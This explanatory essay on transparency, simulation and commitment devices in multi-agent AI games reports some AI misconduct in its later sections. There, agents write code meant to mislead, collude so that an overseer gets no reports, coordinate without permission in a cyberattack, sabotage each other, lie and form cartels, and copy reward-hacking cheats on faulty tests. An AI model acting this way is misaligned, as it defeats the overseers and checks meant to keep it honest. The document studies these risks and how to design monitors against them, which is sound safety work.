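A language model can get such evidence by reading its partner's program before the game. In the code-reading tests by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, the best model misjudged about 12% of the programs. Other models made many more mistakes unless they reasoned step by step. Mistral Small misjudged 60% of the programs when it answered immediately and 20% when it reasoned first.

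If the best model is equally accurate with cooperators and defectors, it would accept 88% of cooperators and 12% of defectors. That is a ratio of about 7, and conditional cooperation in the running Prisoner's Dilemma needs a ratio of only 2. But these programs weren't written to fool a language model, and a principal who wants to exploit the model can look for a program that it misjudges.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also tested agents that did try to deceive. They used Kimi K2, which judged about 87% of the test programs correctly when it reasoned step by step. They told some agents only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to use deception where it helped. Each agent wrote a program, and in later rounds saw its opponent's previous program before writing a new one. Each program played ten moves of either the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game,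 in which players collect coins on a grid and can take coins that belong to the other player.

The deceptive agents tried to exploit others most often, and only they regularly wrote code that seemed meant mainly to mislead. They gained little from it. Both they and the pure payoff maximisers exploited the cooperative agents only moderately. Since the same model wrote and read all the programs, the results don't show how a weaker reader would do against a stronger deceiver.

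The agents' programs examined the opponent's code most in the first round and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and closer to tit-for-tat, which doesn't require reading the opponent's code. Much of the cooperation may therefore have come from repeated play rather than from reading code.

The researchers also simulated populations in which more successful types of agent spread, and the long-run outcome depended on the game. In the Coin Game, the payoff maximisers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones, even though deception gained little against cooperators.

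In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a language model, o4-mini, to write each agent's program in response to its partner's code. The two sides took turns, and the model revised each program using error messages and the results of test games. In three simple coordination games, the agents quickly found the best joint outcome, including one where some mismatched choices gave both players −30 instead of the best payoff of 11. In a harder game, where two agents had to collect food together on a grid, performance varied widely and fell in later steps. The researchers kept the best pair of programs found along the way.

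In all of these tests, both sides wanted the same outcome. Lin and colleagues point out that agents have no reason to deceive each other in fully cooperative settings. They didn't measure how often the model misread code, and they didn't test it on deceptive programs.

Their method would also face the bootstrapping problem in the running Prisoner's Dilemma. The language model reads the partner's code while writing a program, but the finished program doesn't read code itself. Its move therefore can't depend on which program the partner submits, so the partner's best reply is to defect.

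## When being seen does harm

An agent that can read its partner's program may use what it learns to cooperate with the partner or to exploit it. Transparency can also hurt people outside the interaction, because agents that trust each other can work together against them.

### Losing the advantage of surprise

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random wins as often as they lose, whatever the opponent does. Suppose Bob sends a robot to play this way for him, and Alice can simulate it. If her simulation reproduces the robot's random numbers, she learns its exact move and wins every time. If she can learn only the probabilities, knowing that each move has a one-third chance doesn't help her.

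Kovařík and colleagues point out that the randomness has to be inside the robot. If Bob instead picks at random from three robots that always play rock, paper and scissors respectively, either kind of simulation shows Alice which move the chosen robot will play.

The loss can be larger in other games. Suppose Bob picks a number from 1 to 100, and Alice wins 1 from him if she guesses it and pays him 1 if she doesn't. Bob gains 0.98 on average if he picks at random, but he loses 1 every time if Alice can simulate his exact choice for free.

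Both games are *zero-sum*, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. Kovařík and colleagues (2023) proved that simulation never benefits the simulated player in such games, whatever resources it takes to run. The best protection is randomness that nobody else can predict. A player who uses the best possible probabilities loses nothing if the opponent learns them.

### Agents known to yield

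Bargaining isn't zero-sum, because both sides lose if they fail to agree. But an agent can still do worse if the other side knows how it will bargain. In this version of Chicken, each agent either yields or holds out for the larger share. Alice's payoff is listed first.

| | Bob's agent yields | Bob's agent holds out |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice yields** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Alice holds out** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

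If Alice can see that Bob's agent will yield, she holds out, and Bob gets 1. An assistant trained to be agreeable and then sent to bargain would be in this position. An extorter relies on its partner adapting predictably, so learning agents have a related weakness.

But if Bob knows that Alice will look, he can submit an agent that always holds out. Alice's best response is then to yield, and Bob gets 3. So being seen helps an agent that has committed to a tough position, as it helped the leader in Bagwell's example of two firms. Kovařík and colleagues found that if Alice receives a small payment for simulating, so that she always does it, the only equilibrium left in games like this is the one that favours Bob.

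The ability to simulate the other player can therefore hurt the observer, even when simulation is free and voluntary. In another example, the observer gets 2 and the other player gets 1 when simulation is impossible. Free simulation adds an equilibrium in which these payoffs are reversed. The observed player can commit to a move that it would never make unobserved, and the observer's best reply to that move favours the observed player. The old equilibrium still exists but becomes fragile. The observer might want to promise not to simulate, but it would have to prove that it had kept the promise.

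Mutual transparency makes a fairer outcome possible. Suppose both principals submit a program that yields to an exact copy of itself and holds out against anything else. Both programs then yield, and each principal gets 2. If one principal switches to a different program, the other's program holds out, so neither gains by switching: the one who switches gets 0 by holding out or 1 by yielding.

This arrangement fails if Alice can see Bob's program but he can't see hers. She can switch to holding out and get 3 without being detected. The same kind of undetectable deviation rules out cooperation in the running Prisoner's Dilemma example. One-sided transparency was enough in the trust game because only the robot could betray anyone. Even mutual transparency doesn't stop two principals from both submitting programs that always hold out, which gives them 0 each.

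Current language models seem to make poor use of what they know about the other side. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told negotiating agents their partner's preferences. The agents understood these accurately and early, but this did not reliably improve their results. When only one side had this information, it often made concessions and got less in return. The final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers.

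*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) measures the worst-case losses when an agent openly discloses private information, because its computer-controlled opponent fully exploits a known reservation price, the worst price the agent would accept. Current language models often fail to do this, but that gives the agent's principal little protection, since the next model may bargain better.

### When revealing less is better for both

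An observer who learns too much can destroy a deal that both sides want. In an example from the 2023 paper, Alice suggests that she and Bob start a business that would earn each of them 100. Bob would keep the profits in an account with a four-letter password. If Alice steals the profits, she gets 200 and Bob gets −10. If she guesses the password wrong, she goes to jail and gets −999.

There are 456,976 possible passwords, so Alice wouldn't try to guess, and Bob can safely agree to start the business. But if she can easily simulate his choices, she will learn the password and take the money. Bob expects this and refuses. Both would be better off if simulating him were too hard to be worthwhile.

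The 2024 paper shows that a less revealing kind of simulation can avoid this problem. Its theorem says that in some games, both players gain from a new equilibrium if Alice can learn the robot's probabilities, but not if she can learn its exact choices. The proof adds a password to the earlier game in which Alice could trust the robot fully, partly or not at all:

- Bob's robot protects its earnings with one of three passwords.
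- A correct guess gives Alice the amount at stake plus 1, and an incorrect guess loses her twice as much. If the passwords are equally likely, she loses on average by guessing.
- Either player can refuse to take part, but then both get −200.

If exact simulation is easy, Alice can always find out the password. Bob ends up with 1 less if he is robbed than if he refuses to take part, so he nearly always refuses, and both get close to −200. If Alice can learn only probabilities, she can use what she learns about how often the robot cooperates, but knowing that each password is equally likely doesn't help her guess the right one. The equilibrium in which she earned about 3.4 and Bob about 17.2 therefore still holds.

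The less revealing simulation isn't always better. In the basic trust game, which had no password to protect, learning only the probabilities removed the whole benefit. The observer needs to know how the robot will treat her, without learning the secrets that would let her rob its owner.

Lowering an observer's payoff each time it looks can also limit how much it looks. Kovařík and colleagues describe a game in which one player can simulate the other, and both benefit only if simulating lowers the simulator's payoff, but not by too much. Either player can refuse to play, and the game is unfair to the simulator if she never simulates and to the other player if she always does.

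### Disclosing secrets conditionally

Sometimes the other side needs to know the secret itself. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) consider two countries disputing territory. Suppose the territory is worth 100 and a war would reduce each country's payoff by 10. Country 1 offers a division, and if country 2 rejects it, they fight.

Country 2 would win 60% of the time with a strong army and 30% of the time with a weak one. Its expected payoff from war is therefore 50 if its army is strong and 20 if it is weak. Country 1 doesn't know whether the army is strong, but thinks there is a 20% chance that it is.

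If country 1 offers 50, country 2 always accepts, and country 1 keeps 50. If country 1 offers 20, a weak country 2 accepts, leaving country 1 with 80, but a strong one fights, leaving country 1 with 30 on average. The low offer is worth 70 overall, so country 1 makes it. The countries then go to war whenever country 2 is strong, even though both would have preferred a deal that gave country 2, say, 55.

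A strong country 2 could let inspectors in to prove its strength, but they would also learn which of its two sites is the weak point. Suppose a surprise attack on the weak point brings country 1 a gain of 10 and country 2 a loss of 30, while an attack on the other site brings country 1 a loss of 20. Without an inspection, country 1 would have to guess the site and would lose 5 on average, so it doesn't attack. After an inspection, it would offer country 2 a share of 50 and attack the weak point, which would leave country 2 with 20. Country 2 does better by refusing the inspection and fighting.

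DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is a *commitment device*, such as a program, that can examine the other side's device before deciding what to disclose and how to act. Both countries submit a device that follows these rules:

1. If the other device is the agreed one, disclose everything to it and follow the agreed plan.
2. Otherwise, disclose nothing to it and punish its owner.

The plan might forbid any attack and give 55 to a strong country 2 and 22 to a weak one. Country 1 would then get 71.4 on average. Country 1 and both types of country 2 would do better than before. Country 1 can't use the inspection to plan an attack. A device that allowed one would not be the agreed device, and country 1 would then learn nothing.

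### What the folk theorem requires

Under the folk theorem for these devices, a set of payoffs can occur in equilibrium exactly when it is *feasible* and *interim individually rational*. Payoffs are feasible if some joint plan produces them, and that plan may depend on everyone's private information and on a shared source of randomness. They are interim individually rational if each player, knowing its own private information but not the others', expects at least as much as it could get from its best response to the others' punishment.

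In the example, country 2 can punish country 1 by rejecting every offer. War would then give country 1 an average of 54, so any plan must give it at least that much. Country 1 gets 70 without any devices, so the theorem also allows plans that make it worse off. As in ordinary program games, somebody still has to choose among many equilibria.

Without verification, a weak country 2 would claim to be strong so that it got 55 instead of 22, and the plan would fail. In an earlier model by Françoise Forges, players could commit to actions but could not prove their private information, so a plan could not give anyone a reason to lie. DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem doesn't have this requirement because disclosure in their model is verifiable.

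Punishers must keep their secrets from the player they are punishing, who could otherwise use those secrets to reduce the punishment. A device loses this protection if it discloses its secrets to everyone before determining whether they will cooperate.

Comparing devices for an exact match has the same weakness as CliqueBot, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also wrote a version of εGroundedFairBot that handles private information. It discloses its secrets and follows the plan if it finds that the other programs would do the same, and with a small probability ε, it does both unconditionally. With ε at 1%, a player can gain at most about 2% of the game's largest payoff by switching to another program.

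DiGiovanni and Clifton say that no current AI system or human institution meets the practical demands. Each side must prove that the code it has shared is the code that controls its behavior. Sharing that code may also reveal secrets before either side has agreed to disclose them. One answer is to keep the secrets in a separate part of the program. Another is to put copies of both agents in a secure box, where they can read each other's full code but report only the resulting decisions about what to disclose and do. The box deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything else.

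Developers would also have to make their commitment devices compatible. An agent may be unable to tell what a separately trained agent has committed to, especially if the commitments are hidden in the weights of a neural network.

### When silence gives the answer away

When an agent can prove a fact, refusing to prove it may reveal it. Suppose a product is equally likely to be worth 0, 10, 20 or 30, and buyers pay what they expect it to be worth. If no seller disclosed anything, every product would sell for 15, so sellers whose products are worth 20 or 30 prove it. The remaining products are worth 5 on average, so sellers whose products are worth 10 prove it too. Buyers then know that a silent seller's product is worth nothing.

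Economists call this process *unravelling*. Because of it, a right to stay silent may protect nobody. The seller with a quality of 10 would have earned 15 if no seller could prove its quality, but now it earns 10, whether it discloses its quality or buyers can see it anyway.

Unravelling stops early if enough sellers have no way to prove quality. Suppose half of them can't, and buyers don't know which half. A silent seller's product is then worth about 11.7 on average, so a seller with a quality of 10 does slightly better by staying silent than by disclosing. Unravelling also stops early if proof is expensive. If proof costs 6, a seller with a quality of 10 would keep only 4 after disclosing, but gets 5 by staying silent.

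In the war example, Country 2 can't prove its strength without also revealing the location of its weak point. It refuses inspection even when it is strong, so its refusal doesn't show that it is weak. Before treating an agent's silence as a bad sign, a partner should consider what else the agent would have to reveal. Silence is more suspicious if the agent could prove the relevant fact without revealing anything else.

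### Cooperation at other people's expense

Whatever helps two agents cooperate also helps them collude. Suppose two sellers play the running Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating means keeping prices high and defecting means undercutting the other. If both cooperate, each earns 1 more than if both undercut, but their customers might lose 3. The payoff table leaves out the customers, so a signal accurate enough to sustain an honest partnership can also sustain a cartel.

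Duclaux and colleagues define collusion as coordination that benefits the agents by their own preferences but defeats the purpose of the arrangement they are in. For example, an overseer might ask two AI systems to report each other's mistakes. If each gains by reporting the other, but both prefer neither reporting to both reporting, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and if they cooperate with each other, the overseer gets no reports. In their experiments, greater transparency increased this kind of cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues therefore suggest that designers control what agents can learn about each other.

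Similarity between agents may create the same risk without any exchange of code. Most of the models that Kundu and colleagues tested cooperated when told that their partner reasoned as they did. If this carries over to oversight, a model may be poorly suited to checking its own copies.

Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes real cases from 2026 in which AI agents that were meant to work independently coordinated without permission. In one, OpenAI's agents cited what their peers were doing as a reason to continue a cyberattack. Anderson recommends that monitors always be different models from the agents they watch, ideally from a different model family.

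Anderson also cites an experiment in which Anthropic gave agents conflicting goals in a shared codebase, and they often escalated to sabotaging one another. Training agents to resist exploitation can have side effects. After Anthropic added training of this kind, Claude models in a simulated business competition lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels. Anthropic attributed this behavior to the combination of that training and training on business tasks, and the behavior disappeared when the company removed both.

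### Cheating that others can see

Agents can also spread harmful behavior by copying one another, without any agreement between them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which AI agents solved programming problems. Each problem had one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The rules forbade tricks to pass it and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

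Agents using the main model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, they could read a record of what their teammates had submitted and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Among agents that saw a cheating submission accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Agents cheated less often when they saw that a cheat had been rejected, but many still cheated. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that cheated fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw those cheats went on to cheat. Vaid offers two explanations, which may both be true: an accepted cheat looks like permission, and any working cheat shows an agent how to pass a test that honest code fails.

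The effect varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In most experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat, and every task was a programming problem with the same kind of flaw. The results therefore don't show how often such cheating starts on its own in other kinds of work.

Openness also helped honest agents discourage cheating. In one experiment, the record included a single cheat that was not marked as accepted. Without a warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 when one honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, and to 2 when two teammates posted one. But warnings were less effective if the system had already accepted the cheat. In a comparison using the same warning, 82% of agents cheated in that case, compared with 20% when the cheat was unlabelled.

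### Who should see what

These results favour controlling particular pieces of information over closing the whole record. Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes tests that the agents can't see, and that warnings reach the team before the work is accepted. Removing rejected cheats from the record might also help, but nobody has tested this. Closing the record would stop agents from copying cheats from it, but they would also lose access to each other's honest work and possibly to each other's warnings.

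Limits on what agents know about each other needn't apply to an overseer. An overseer trying to catch collusion benefits from seeing without being seen, much as a player would in rock-paper-scissors. It can read the agents' messages and choose at random which work to inspect. Outsiders would need similar access to DiGiovanni and Clifton's conditional devices, since two agents could otherwise use them to keep a harmful agreement private.

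The case for limiting what agents can see of each other is strongest when they are supposed to check one another, because their independence is the reason for using more than one. Even then, limits may not be enough if the agents share a model and can guess what the others will do. For agents that trade with each other, the same limits would remove the evidence that lets them trust a partner and make defectors harder to recognise.

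Many agents will be in some situations where being seen helps and others where it does harm, so it matters what each source of information shows and to whom. A record of whether sellers delivered their goods helps buyers avoid fraud, but showing sellers one another's prices as soon as they change would help them detect and punish any seller who undercuts the rest.
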